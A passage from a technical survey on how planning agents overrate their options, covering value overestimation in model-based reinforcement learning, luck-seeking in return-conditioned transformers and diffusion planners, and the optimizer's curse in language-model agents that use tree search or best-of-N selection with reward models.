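| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, walking on slides | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

One explanation for errors in learned values is a mismatch between the planner and the learned policy. The planner chooses the agent's actions, but the critic learns the value of following the policy. If the critic overrates an action that the policy favors and the planner avoids, the agent never takes that action, so no new data correct the estimate.

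Their example is a graph of six states, two of which end the episode. The agent knows every reward along the way but misjudges the endings. Suppose the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 2, but the agent values the bad one at 12. When the agent starts on the left, moving to the bad ending also carries a penalty of 5. A planner that looks one step ahead scores that move at 7 and correctly goes to the good ending every time, so it never learns that the bad one is worth only 2. A greedy agent that looked only at the values of the endings would go to the bad one and correct its estimate. When the planner later starts on the right, where reaching the bad ending carries no extra penalty, it scores that ending at 12 and goes there.

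If the bad ending were an irreversible loss, no number of successful runs from the left would correct the error. The error resembles the extrapolation error of agents that learn from fixed data, even though this agent keeps collecting experience. Lin and colleagues also argue that the problem reinforces itself, because value errors can widen the gap between planner and policy, which moves the new data further from the policy's actions.

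The largest percentages may partly reflect how much better the planner is than the policy, because they compare the estimates with the returns of the policy acting alone. In *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026), TD-MPC2 scored 136 on a humanoid running task with its planner and 8 without it, so an estimate that exactly matched the planner's score would exceed the policy's by 1,600%. The planner's advantage can't explain all of the error, since Chang and colleagues found that the critic can overestimate the planner's own returns too.

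### How looking ahead reduces the damage

Lin and colleagues also give a theorem, adapted from earlier work, that explains why TD-MPC2 does well in some tasks despite large value errors. For a planner that looks $H$ steps ahead, the value lost compared with the best policy is in the long run at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[C + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \frac{\gamma^H(1+\gamma^2)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon\right]$$

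Here $\epsilon$ is the largest value error, $\epsilon_p$ is the loss from an imperfect search, and $C$ is the effect of errors in the world model. With $\gamma = 0.99$, looking three steps ahead instead of one cuts the multiplier on $\epsilon$ by two thirds.

A longer plan gives the model's errors more time to accumulate, so $C$ grows with $H$. But the fraction in front shrinks. If values can be as large as the rewards allow, the two effects cancel exactly, and model errors contribute

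$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}\,\epsilon_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

at every horizon, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\epsilon_m$ the largest error in the model's transition probabilities.

Searching gets harder with a longer horizon, however. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one action moves forward and every other action leads to a dead end. With $A$ actions, the chance that at least one of $m$ random sequences of $n$ steps avoids the dead end is

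$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

If a planner samples 1,000 action sequences uniformly at random, with ten possible actions at each step, its chance of including the best sequence is 63% for three steps and about one in ten million for ten. At ten steps, it will almost certainly miss the best sequence even if its model and values are perfect. TD-MPC2 reduces this problem by taking some of its sequences from its learned policy.

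The theorem also takes the value error as given. If the planner's choice of data makes that error larger, looking ahead can lose some or all of its advantage.

### Evidence of underestimation and small errors

Spieler and Behnke repeated the measurement on a task in which a simulated dog runs. TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training but underestimated them by the end, and the errors were smaller than in Lin and colleagues' results. They conclude that the cause may be more complicated than a steady upward bias.

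In a further test, TD-MPC2's critic evaluated the actions of a much stronger policy. A critic trained without planning greatly underestimated their value and predicted nearly the same return for every episode, probably because it had never seen such good behavior. A critic trained with the planner underestimated them by less, apparently because the planner's random sequences had led the agent to explore more widely, which corrected some of the errors.

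They also found little sign of model exploitation in Acrobot, where an agent swings up a two-part pendulum. They attribute the close match between predicted and actual returns to short plans and frequent replanning. However, Acrobot has a very small action space, and Lin and colleagues found large errors mainly in tasks with many joints.

### Bringing the policy closer to the planner

TD-M(PC)², Lin and colleagues' modified agent, trains the policy to favor actions that the planner was likely to take. The policy maximizes

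$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a \mid s) + \beta\log\mu(a \mid s)\right]$$

where $\mu$ describes the planner's past choices. The $\alpha$ term keeps the policy's actions varied, and the $\beta$ term penalizes actions that the planner rarely chose.

The constraint brought the value estimates much closer to the measured returns in all four tasks. The average final score more than doubled across the humanoid tasks but improved only slightly across seven other tasks. Changing the strength of the constraint made little difference in the two tasks where this was tested, and a policy that only imitated the planner did almost as well. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from avoiding actions that the agent hasn't tested.

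The constraint helps on some tasks but not others. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, report that TD-M(PC)² scored 852 on humanoid running and TD-MPC2 scored 196, though TD-M(PC)² had trained for 50% longer. On a hard balancing task, TD-M(PC)² scored 98 and TD-MPC2 scored 102. *DPMPC* (2026) reports that two methods with Gaussian policies had large value errors throughout training on the running task. A Gaussian policy centers on one action, so it can't closely match a planner that switches between several quite different ones.

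### Averaging models and penalizing disagreement

Chang and colleagues made the critic more pessimistic without changing the policy. They first added a planner to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts without one. MR.Q's world model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's, yet planning lowered MR.Q's scores and raised TD-MPC2's. When they trained the critics on the lowest estimate from an ensemble, planning began to help, and the new agent outperformed earlier methods across more than 50 tasks.

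An agent can also average the predictions of several world models. In the earlier example with the drop, suppose one of four models misses the drop and predicts 10, while the others correctly predict −20. The average is −12.5, so the planner avoids the drop. Averaging doesn't help if all four models miss it.

*Efficient TDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with BMPC, a version of TD-MPC2 whose policy imitates the planner. On five tasks, using two, four and eight models raised the average score over training by 10%, 22% and 33%. The full agent, EfficientTDMPC, also averages scores over plans of different lengths, so the planner can't choose an action sequence only because the value at its end is inflated. It reached BMPC's final performance with 57% fewer environment steps.

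EfficientTDMPC also adds pessimism to a step from BMPC, which regularly replans from stored states and trains its policy on the new plans. The agent never carries out these plans, so experience can't correct them. Evers and colleagues therefore subtract ten times the standard error of the predicted return when scoring them. With eight predictions, from four models and two critics, this penalty is about 3.5 times the predictions' standard deviation. It helped only in tasks where an episode can end early, for example because the robot falls, so they use it only there.

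Spieler and Behnke instead penalize disagreement between critics while the agent chooses its actions. They tried the penalty on agents that had already finished training. The table shows average scores on three groups of tasks.

| Tasks | TD-MPC2 | TD-MPC2 with penalty | BMPC | BMPC with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 657 | 652 | 711 | 712 |
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
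| HumanoidBench | 761 | 166 | 769 | 608 |

The large drops on HumanoidBench come mostly from one reaching task. BMPC improved on five of the other seven tasks and stayed about the same on two.

Disagreement does carry some information about errors. On the dog-running task, its correlation with the size of BMPC's value error was 0.68. But the formula for the penalty has a flaw that matters for hazards. It multiplies the critics' average estimate by their standard deviation:

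$$u = \text{average}(Q)\times\text{standard deviation}(Q)$$

The planner subtracts $0.01u$ from the score. If the average is negative, $u$ is also negative, so the penalty becomes a bonus. For a dangerous state with an average value of −50, a standard deviation of 10 would raise the score by 5, while a standard deviation of 1 would raise it by only 0.5. The planner would favor the dangerous states where its critics' estimates differ most. Subtracting a multiple of just the standard deviation avoids this.

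Boyalakuntla and colleagues penalize disagreement by subtracting up to half a standard deviation from the value at the end of each plan. Their agent, PL-MPC, also makes two other changes to TD-M(PC)². Removing only the disagreement penalty lowered the average score from 387 to 206 on the hard balancing task and from 466 to 296 on a hurdles task. The success rate fell from 19% to zero on both. Each average covers three training runs with very different results, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

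### Accidents under different planners

Nearly all of these results are scores rather than measures of accidents. The balancing result comes closest, because an episode succeeds only if the agent stays upright for all 1,000 steps. Even the full method failed in 81% of episodes.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) counted safety violations by a simulated robot that had to drive to a series of goals without touching any hazards. The first contact ended the episode. The world model was learned from fixed data and included a network that predicts the distance to the nearest hazard. Every planner tried to keep this distance above a chosen margin. Two planners used sampling, namely the cross-entropy method and MPPI, which gives better sequences more weight. Two others used gradients, one to improve its previous plan and the other to improve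 a sampled plan.

| Planner | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| Gradients from a sampled plan | 21% |
| MPPI | 25% |
| Cross-entropy method | 25% |
| Gradients from the previous plan | 58% |

The differences among the first three could easily be due to chance. For plans of ten steps, every planner overestimated its return by 2.05 to 2.19. These errors are large, since the combined planner's average return was only 1.30 on the easier of the two tasks. Younger expected some optimism because the value network learns mainly from the better actions in the data. There was no evidence that the combined planner exploited the model more than sampling did.

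The planner that improved its previous plan had by far the most violations, but it was also the least optimistic at ten steps. Average bias was therefore a poor predictor of accidents here.

More sampling didn't make the robot safer either. On the easier task, drawing 128 times as many sequences changed MPPI's violation rate from 23% to 24% and the cross-entropy method's from 18% to 26%, although the second increase may be due to chance. MPPI's return rose from 0.87 to 1.15, so more sampling would have looked better to anyone comparing only returns.

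The distance network gave useful warnings in Younger's tests, unlike the model's predictions in Tian and colleagues' tests, which couldn't identify bad plans. For each planner, 93% to 98% of violations followed a plan that the network had marked as too close to a hazard. A violation soon followed about one in 30 marked plans, compared with one in 2,000 of the others. The planners had no fallback, so they acted on the marked plans. Switching to a known safe policy whenever a plan was marked might prevent many violations, but Younger didn't test this.

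A wider margin made the robot safer on the easier task. Violations fell from 57% with no margin to 7% with a margin of half a meter, while the return fell from a peak of 1.9 to 0.6. On the harder task, which had more obstacles, violations fell from 37% to 13% with a margin of 10 or 20 centimeters, then rose to 43% at half a meter, where the planner often found no nearby plan that satisfied the margin.

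## How planners mistake good luck for a good plan

A planner can be too optimistic even if its world model makes no errors. Most actions can have several outcomes. A planner that compares whole imagined futures and keeps the best one selects outcomes as well as actions, even though chance will determine the outcomes when the agent acts.

### A gamble that looks like a sure win

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between two actions. The gamble gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, an average of 0. The steady action gives 6 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 5. The agent learns from records of a policy that chose between them at random.

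They consider two agents that use transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Both agents learn from a fixed dataset and treat states, actions and rewards as one long sequence, like the words in a text.

The Trajectory Transformer predicts how the sequence could continue and plans with *beam search*, which extends several partial sequences at once and keeps those with the highest predicted return. In this example, the model correctly predicts all four outcomes. The sequence with the highest predicted return is the gamble followed by a win, so the agent gambles.

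The Decision Transformer learns to predict which action someone took, given the state and the return that followed. Its designers then give it a target return, usually the highest in the data, and it takes the action it predicts. Here the target is 10, and only the gamble ever returned 10, so this agent gambles too.

More data wouldn't change either choice, because neither agent has misjudged the odds. More planning can make the choice worse. Suppose a planner with a perfect model simulates each action once and picks the one with the better result. It gambles half the time. If it simulates each action ten times and picks the one with the best single result, it gambles 99.9% of the time. If it picks the one with the better average over those ten simulations, it gambles only 5% of the time.

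### Why a modest target can fail

By Bayes' rule, an agent that has learned perfectly from its data and receives a target return $R$ takes action $a$ with probability

$$p(a \mid s,R) = \frac{p(R \mid s,a)\,p(a \mid s)}{p(R \mid s)}$$

where $p(a \mid s)$ is how often the action appears in the data. The action's average return doesn't appear in the formula. What counts is how often the action led to exactly this return.

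In Villaflor and colleagues' example, a target of 6 would make the agent choose the steady action. But *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a case where a modest target fails. One action always returns 1, while another returns 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. Both actions appear equally often in the data. When the agent aims for 1, it takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has.

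How often the data collector chose each action also matters. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes two levers, the better of which is rarely pulled in the data. Suppose the good lever gives a reward of 1 on 90% of pulls and the bad one on 10%, but only 10% of the recorded pulls were of the good lever. Each lever then accounts for half the recorded rewards. An agent given a target reward of 1 therefore pulls each lever half the time and averages 0.5, when it could average 0.9 by always pulling the good one.

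Paster and colleagues prove that this kind of agent can reliably reach a target only if knowing that an attempt reached the target adds no information about how the environment responded beyond what the earlier states and actions provide. A return of 10 from the gamble fails this condition because it shows that the gamble won.

In an environment without randomness, every target passes because repeating the same actions always gives the same result. Paster and colleagues point out that most standard benchmarks, including Atari games and simulated walking robots, have little or no randomness, so testing on them doesn't reveal the problem.

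### Control as inference

The same optimism appears in a theory that treats decision making as a question about probabilities. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds an imaginary event to every step, which says that the step was "optimal". Its probability is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward. The agent assumes that every step was optimal and works out which actions it probably took. With no discounting, this gives

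$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[e^{V(s')}\right]$$

This is the entropic risk measure with $\beta = 1$, applied to chance in the environment. It gives the gamble a value of 9.3 and the steady action a value of 5.4. The agent gambles 98% of the time.

Levine explains that the agent in effect assumes it can influence the environment. When the agent assumes success, it changes the probabilities it assigns to outcomes as well as to actions. Given that the gamble was "optimal", its estimate of the chance of losing falls from one half to about two in a billion, so it plans as if the gamble almost always wins.

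The result also depends on the units of the reward. If a designer divided every reward by ten, the gamble would be worth 0.43 and the steady action 0.50. The agent would then slightly prefer the steady action, even though the choice was the same.

Levine's correction holds the environment's probabilities fixed and lets only the policy change. The formula then uses a plain average of $V(s')$, which restores the values of 0 and 5. With these values, the agent gambles less than 1% of the time. If the environment isn't random, the correction makes no difference.

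### Taking luck out of the target

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, replaces each recorded return with an average that luck doesn't affect. One network learns to sort the recorded attempts into clusters that don't help a second network predict the next state. ESPER then labels each attempt with its cluster's average return and trains an agent on these labels. In the example with the gamble, the clusters would ideally match the two actions, with labels of 0 and 5. An agent given a target of 5 would then choose the steady action.

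The table shows each method's best average return on three tasks with randomness, where 1 is the most any policy could achieve. CQL, the conservative method for fixed data, learns average values and doesn't use a target return.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

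Yang and colleagues object that two very different behaviors can have the same average return, so an agent trained on averages may blend them. Their method gives the agent a code that summarizes the future. Training removes any information in the code about rewards or next states that the past and the current action don't reveal. To act, the agent samples many codes, estimates the average return of each and follows the one with the highest estimate.

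This estimate provably equals the true average if training is perfect and the data match the environment. In practice the estimates contain errors, so picking the highest one brings back the optimizer's curse. On FrozenLake, a grid of slippery ice, the method did about as well as the Decision Transformer when the data came from a fairly good policy, and better when the data were poor.

### Planning for the worst response

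Villaflor and colleagues chose a more cautious correction for self-driving cars. Their planner, SPLT, uses one transformer to predict the agent's behavior and another to predict how the world responds. Each transformer has at most 16 codes, which stand for different possibilities. A code for the agent might mean that it follows the car ahead closely, and a code for the world might mean that the car ahead brakes.

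SPLT simulates every combination, up to 256 in all. If $\hat{R}_{ij}$ is the predicted return of behavior $i$ under response $j$, it chooses the behavior that achieves

$$\max_i \min_j \hat{R}_{ij}$$

The car takes the first action of that plan and then plans again. In the example, the worst result is −10 for the gamble and 4 for the steady action, so SPLT chooses the steady action.

The first test used a simulated car following another along a straight road. Half the time, the leading car braked hard at the last moment, and the car behind couldn't tell in advance whether it would. The car behind earned reward for distance travelled and lost 100 points if it crashed. Two further tests used CARLA, a driving simulator. In one, NoCrash, cars drove in dense traffic through a town that wasn't in the training data. The other had harder routes with lane changes and highways.

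| Method | Braking test, success | NoCrash, success | Harder routes, collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 100% | 96.3% | 1.9 |
| Decision Transformer, highest target | 50% | 92.0% | 1.7 |
| Decision Transformer, tuned target | 100% | 96.0% | 1.5 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 100% | 89.0% | 3.2 |
| Imitating the data | 100% | 95.3% | 4.6 |
| IQL | not tested | 99.0% | 2.1 |

The braking test gives the clearest evidence that this optimism causes accidents. With the highest target, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. The Trajectory Transformer didn't crash with its usual settings, but its success rate fell to 92% when it searched more aggressively. SPLT avoided every crash without being overly cautious, since its average return of 78.5 nearly matched that of the best driver in the data.

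The evidence from CARLA is weaker. The Decision Transformer, even with the highest target, had slightly fewer collisions than SPLT on the harder routes, though its results varied widely between training runs. Tuning the target helped in all three tests, but Villaflor and colleagues found the best value arbitrary and hard to guess without trying it. IQL, which learns cautious Q-values from fixed data and doesn't plan for the worst case, had the highest success rate on NoCrash.

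### What worst-case planning costs

Worst-case planning ignores how likely each outcome is. Suppose an action gives a reward of 100 in 99% of attempts and 3 in the other 1%, while the alternative always gives 4. A worst-case planner chooses the alternative because 4 is greater than 3.

Li, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*, measured the harm from this mistake in CARLA. Their method, UNREST, estimates how much each chance event changes the return. The agent aims for a high return over the stretch before the next uncertain moment when chance matters little, but drops the target and imitates the expert driver in the data when chance matters a lot. The table shows results in the training town, with scores out of 100. A higher infraction score means fewer or less serious infractions.

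| Method | Infraction score | Share of route completed | Overall driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 57.4 | 82.6% | 55.2 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 63.6 | 78.4% | 58.3 |
| ESPER | 56.2 | 77.3% | 54.8 |
| Dichotomy of Control | 60.3 | 79.2% | 56.9 |
| SPLT | 73.9 | 36.7% | 57.8 |
| UNREST | 70.2 | 83.8% | 63.5 |

SPLT had the best infraction score but completed little more than a third of its routes because it often stood still. A car that barely moves has fewer chances to break a rule, so the score probably overstates how safely SPLT drives. Standing still in traffic can also be dangerous. UNREST came close to SPLT's infraction score while completing most of its routes.

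ESPER and Dichotomy of Control barely outperformed the Decision Transformer here, despite their advantages in simpler tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that both methods struggle to learn from long, complicated drives. A guarantee that assumes perfect training may therefore be of little use for driving.

SPLT can also miss risks. It considers at most 16 ways the world might respond, so it may leave out a rare hazard. Yang and colleagues add that its codes can still reflect luck. For example, a code meant to describe the agent's behavior could come to mean "pull out when the other driver gives way", even though the agent doesn't control the other driver.

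### Chess with the opponent left out

In chess, the uncertainty comes from an opponent who wants the plan to fail. The program MuZero learns a model of a game and uses it to search through possible moves. In its usual two-player form, the search includes the opponent's moves. In *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021) also trained a single-player form that searches only its own moves and treats the opponent as part of the environment. They trained both forms on about 3.5 million human games.

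The single-player form played far worse against Stockfish, a strong chess program. Searching longer made it even weaker, and three times as much training didn't help. Ozair and colleagues attribute the drop to a model that doesn't account for the opponent's unpredictable replies.

A form of wishful thinking probably also contributes to the drop. Suppose the program considers moving a knight and then capturing the queen. In the recorded games where a player made those two moves, the opponent had left the queen unprotected, so a model given only the player's moves would predict that the opponent will do so again. The planned capture selects games that went well, just as a target return of 10 does.

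Ozair and colleagues added codes for the opponent's replies and let the search branch over them. The search can favor the replies that are best for the program, favor the worst ones, or choose replies according to their predicted probabilities. When it favored the worst replies, the program matched the strength of two-player MuZero. It did less well with predicted probabilities, and longer searches didn't seem to help. Those probabilities came from human players of mixed ability, who made mistakes that Stockfish wouldn't. Planning for the worst suits chess, where the opponent is trying to win, better than it suits driving, where most other drivers aren't trying to cause a crash.

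A later version, Stochastic MuZero, separates the program's action from the chance event that follows it. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports that it averaged about 510,000 points in 2048, a game where a new tile appears at random after each move. That score was comparable to those of other learning methods. *SkyNet* (2026) notes that Stochastic MuZero still doesn't handle hidden information, such as an opponent's cards.

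### Newer sequence models and diffusion planners

Researchers still treat luck as an open problem for the Decision Transformer. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists randomness and excessive optimism among the model's known limitations. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) presents a method that relabels the recorded attempts so that the agent is more robust in games with random events.

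*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes other recent models that replace the recorded return with a learned value. This removes the effect of luck only if the learned value averages over chance and replaces the luckiest returns as well as the unluckiest. Li and colleagues tested one such method, ACT, which had an infraction score of 61.8, better than the Decision Transformer's 57.4 but well below UNREST's 70.2.

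Many newer planners use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a plausible trajectory remains. According to *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), these planners generate good trajectories by sampling from the distribution of trajectories given that every step was optimal. The same assumption made Levine's agent seek risk. If such a planner weighted trajectories by $e^{R}$ in the original example, 98% of its plans would show the gamble winning.

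Some diffusion planners first propose a future state and then look for an action that leads there. *DPDP* (2026) gives the probability of choosing action $a$ to reach a proposed state $g$ as

$$p(a \mid s,g) = \frac{P(g \mid s,a)\,p(a \mid s)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

This is the Decision Transformer's formula with a state in place of the return. If the proposed state is the one reached by winning the gamble, the formula selects the gamble with certainty, even though the gamble leads there only half the time. DPDP also uses a critic to favor actions with higher Q-values, which can help when several actions might reach the proposed state. But the steady action never leads to the winning state, so its probability is zero, and reweighting leaves it at zero.

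High benchmark scores don't rule out this problem. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) compares planners on mazes, kitchen tasks and simulated walking robots, where the same actions nearly always have the same result. A planner that relies on luck can still score well on these tasks because chance rarely affects the outcome.

*Diffusion-based Planning with Learned Viability Filters* (2025) considers random environments and warns that diffusion planners trained on noisy data don't always satisfy hard constraints. Its method generates several plans and checks each with a learned filter. Such a filter can catch a lucky plan if it predicts what usually happens when the agent tries the plan, but not if it checks only whether the imagined trajectory looks safe, because a trajectory in which every gamble succeeds will look safe.

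## Language-model agents that choose among options they score themselves

Many language-model agents also write several answers, commands or plans, score each one and keep the one with the highest score. The scorer may be the same model with a different prompt, or a *reward model*, a network that predicts how good a response is. Either way, the agent picks the option with the highest of several noisy estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies.

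*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which one model proposes the next search query or reasoning step and then scores the result. Language models tend to overrate their own work, so the model scores only how much the latest step added, and the agent adds that number to the previous score. This may help the agent notice useless steps, but one overrated step still raises every later score.

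The agent picks which line of reasoning to extend with probability proportional to $V^{1/r}$, where $V$ is the line's score and $r$ is the share of the budget that remains. At the start, it is twice as likely to extend a line with a score of 0.8 as one with a score of 0.4. With a quarter of the budget left, it is 16 times as likely, so an overrated line can take up most of the remaining budget.

### Noise that averaging removes and bias that it keeps

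A language model may give the same plan a different score each time. It may also have a lasting preference for some plans, for example because they are long. The score of a plan is then

$$\text{score} = \text{true value} + b + \text{noise}$$

where $b$ is the model's bias about that plan. Averaging repeated scores reduces the noise but leaves $b$ unchanged.

In the earlier example, an agent could choose a safe option worth 0 or one of four hazardous options worth −1. Suppose the bias and the noise on each hazardous option both have a standard deviation of 1. An agent that scores each option once takes a hazardous one 67% of the time. Averaging 16 scores lowers this to 52%, and further repeats cannot lower it below about 50%.

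In *PAC-CF*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this bias on the problem of finding the shortest round trip through 50 cities, using cases where the answer was known. They had a language model score the possible next moves and averaged 16 scores for each move. Even then, the best move had an average rank of only 5.11. An agent that kept the four highest-scoring moves would have discarded the best one 64% of the time, and one that kept six would have discarded it 39% of the time. On 24 test problems, keeping four moves at each step never preserved the full optimal route, and keeping six preserved it once.

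These figures cover only what Qian and colleagues call conflict frontiers, which are apparently the decisions where the scores and the optimal route disagreed. The model probably ranks options better over all decisions.

They also work out when an agent can safely discard an option. Suppose the bias is never larger than $L$ in either direction, and the agent has averaged away all the noise. Two equally good options can then differ in score by up to $2L$, so the agent should discard an option only if it scores more than $2L$ below the leader. Bias can also shrink a real difference by up to $2L$, so the true gap has to exceed $4L$ to guarantee that the scores differ by more than $2L$. With scores out of 100 and biases of up to 5 points, re-scoring can't guarantee that the agent can safely discard the worse of two options if their true values are less than 20 points apart.

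The paper's method, PAC-CF, uses practice problems to set the margin. It runs the agent's usual search on them, checks which options led to solutions, and measures how far those options fell below the top score. The agent then keeps every option within that distance of the top score. In one puzzle, the agent has to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8. The model gives scores of 82 and 80 to two dead ends and 76 to dividing 8 by 8, which leads to the solution $4 \times (7-1)$. The agent would miss this solution if it kept only the top two options, but a margin of 6 points is wide enough to include it.

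With one search method, PAC-CF raised the average task score by 4.38 points and cut token use by about 24% in runs that ended naturally. Its guarantee covers the path the original search would have taken, but not the new paths that arise once the agent discards different options. Qian and colleagues call decisions to discard an option irreversible because the search does not return to a discarded branch. In their tests, a mistake makes the agent miss a solution rather than do something harmful.

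### Passing the highest score up a search tree

In a tree search, an agent tries several actions and several follow-ups to each, then combines the later scores into a value for each first action. Many searches use the average. Tang, Chen and Lan (2026), in *Agent Alpha*, use the highest score instead:

$$Q(v) \leftarrow \max\left(Q(v),\ V_{\text{new}}\right)$$

The agent operates a computer by clicking and typing. A language model compares the results of alternative actions side by side and scores each from −1 to 1.

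Tang and colleagues use the maximum mainly because the agent needs only one path that works. A small slip can ruin a task, so a good path may have many bad ones near it, and an average would lower its score. They also argue that an average is slow to reveal a wrong action because earlier high scores offset later low ones, but this seems a better argument against the maximum than for it. If an action first scores 0.9 and its five follow-ups each score −0.8, the average falls to −0.52 but the maximum stays at 0.9.

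If the scores are accurate and every action always has the same result, as Tang and colleagues assume, the maximum is the right choice because the agent can repeat the best path it found. With noisy scores, however, a branch looks better the more the agent explores it, because each extra follow-up is another chance for an error to raise the maximum. When luck affects the results, using the maximum also credits an action for good luck that may not happen again.

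The optimism helped in their tests. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the agent completed 64% of tasks when it used the maximum and 45% when it used the average. The 64% fell to 58% when the agent scored each action separately instead of comparing alternatives. With a stronger model and tuned settings, the agent completed 77%, compared with about 72% for people.

These tests measure success, and a bad branch wastes little more than time because the test computer can return to an earlier state. Some actions outside a test, such as payments, can't be undone this way. The agent can try up to five actions in each of 20 rounds, and it scores an action only after seeing its effect. If one action in 1,000 caused irreversible damage, a search that tried 100 actions would have about a 10% chance of causing it, however accurate the scores were.

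### Best-of-N as N grows

*Best-of-N* is a simpler method. The agent generates $N$ complete responses, scores each and returns the one with the highest score. The score of the winner can only rise as $N$ grows, but its true quality may fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the change in true quality follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the responses from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone.

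Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved how large the loss can become. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) on the model's usual responses. Selection makes each response more or less likely by some factor $w$. With best-of-N this factor is at most $N$, and it averages 1 over the usual responses, so the average of $w^2$ is also at most $N$. The average error on the chosen response is therefore

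$$\mathbb{E}\left[w\,|\text{error}|\right] \;\leq\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[w^2\right]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{error}^2\right]} \;\leq\; \sqrt{N}\,\epsilon$$

Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. The average error can then reach 0.1 with 4 responses, 0.5 with 100, and 1 with 400. No error on this scale can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative from 400 responses onward.

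Large losses do occur in some cases. Suppose a reward model is perfect except that it gives the highest possible score to one worthless response in 400. Its typical error would also be 0.05. Best-of-4 would return a worthless response 1% of the time, and best-of-400 would do so 63% of the time.

A small $N$ limits this risk, but the sample may contain no good responses. Huang and colleagues prove that even with the ideal $N$, the loss can shrink only in proportion to $\epsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the two losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

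The problem disappears if the reward model ranks every response correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that best-of-N is then optimal, even if the scores themselves are wrong.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The behavior of best-of-N also depends on how common very large errors are. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) compares several kinds of error that are independent of a response's true quality. In the table, true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

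| Errors in the scores | True quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1.09 at $N=10$, 2.29 at $N=1{,}000$, and still rising |
| Gumbel, scale 1 (large positive errors are more common) | Levels off at 1 |
| Heavy-tailed (occasional errors are enormous) | Probably falls back towards 0 |

With normal errors, the highest score reflects both quality and luck, so a larger $N$ keeps helping. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score almost always comes from an enormous error and carries hardly any information about quality. The entry for heavy tails is based on a theorem by Kwa and colleagues about responses that score above a rising threshold. Li expects the same result for best-of-$N$ but doesn't prove it.

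Independent errors can't make the chosen response worse than average, because a better response always has at least as good a chance of getting the top score. Best-of-N can do worse than picking at random only if the reward model tends to overrate bad responses more than good ones. If it overrates dangerous plans the most, generating more plans could make the agent less safe than if it took the first one.

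### Pessimistic selection and quantilizers

An agent can lower the scores of responses that the reward model is unsure about, much like an agent that learns from fixed data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combined the scores of several reward models. This improved best-of-N by about 30%, and by about 75% when the training labels contained errors. It also prevented the fall at large $N$, except when the agent used a plain average of models trained on faulty labels, because an average does not penalize disagreement between the models.

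Huang and colleagues instead limit how strongly the agent can favor any one response. Their method gives each response with score $r$ a weight of

$$\frac{\max(r-\lambda,\,0)}{\beta}$$

and returns responses with probabilities proportional to their weights. The designer chooses $\beta$, and the method sets $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1. Suppose four equally common responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is 0.5, so the agent returns the response that scores 0.8 three quarters of the time and the one that scores 0.6 otherwise. With $\beta = 0.05$ it always returns the top one.

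For a given $\beta$, the method puts a fixed limit on how many times more likely any response can become, however many responses the agent generates. With the right $\beta$, its loss is within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee. But the right $\beta$ depends on the reward model's error and on how often the language model writes good responses, which the designer may not know. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, best-of-N became less accurate at large $N$, while this method did not.

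In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider that method too conservative because it discourages every unusual response, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses. The network's prediction error is larger on unusual responses, so the agent subtracts a multiple of this error from each response's score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a small language model, first at the best $N$ and then at $N=512$.

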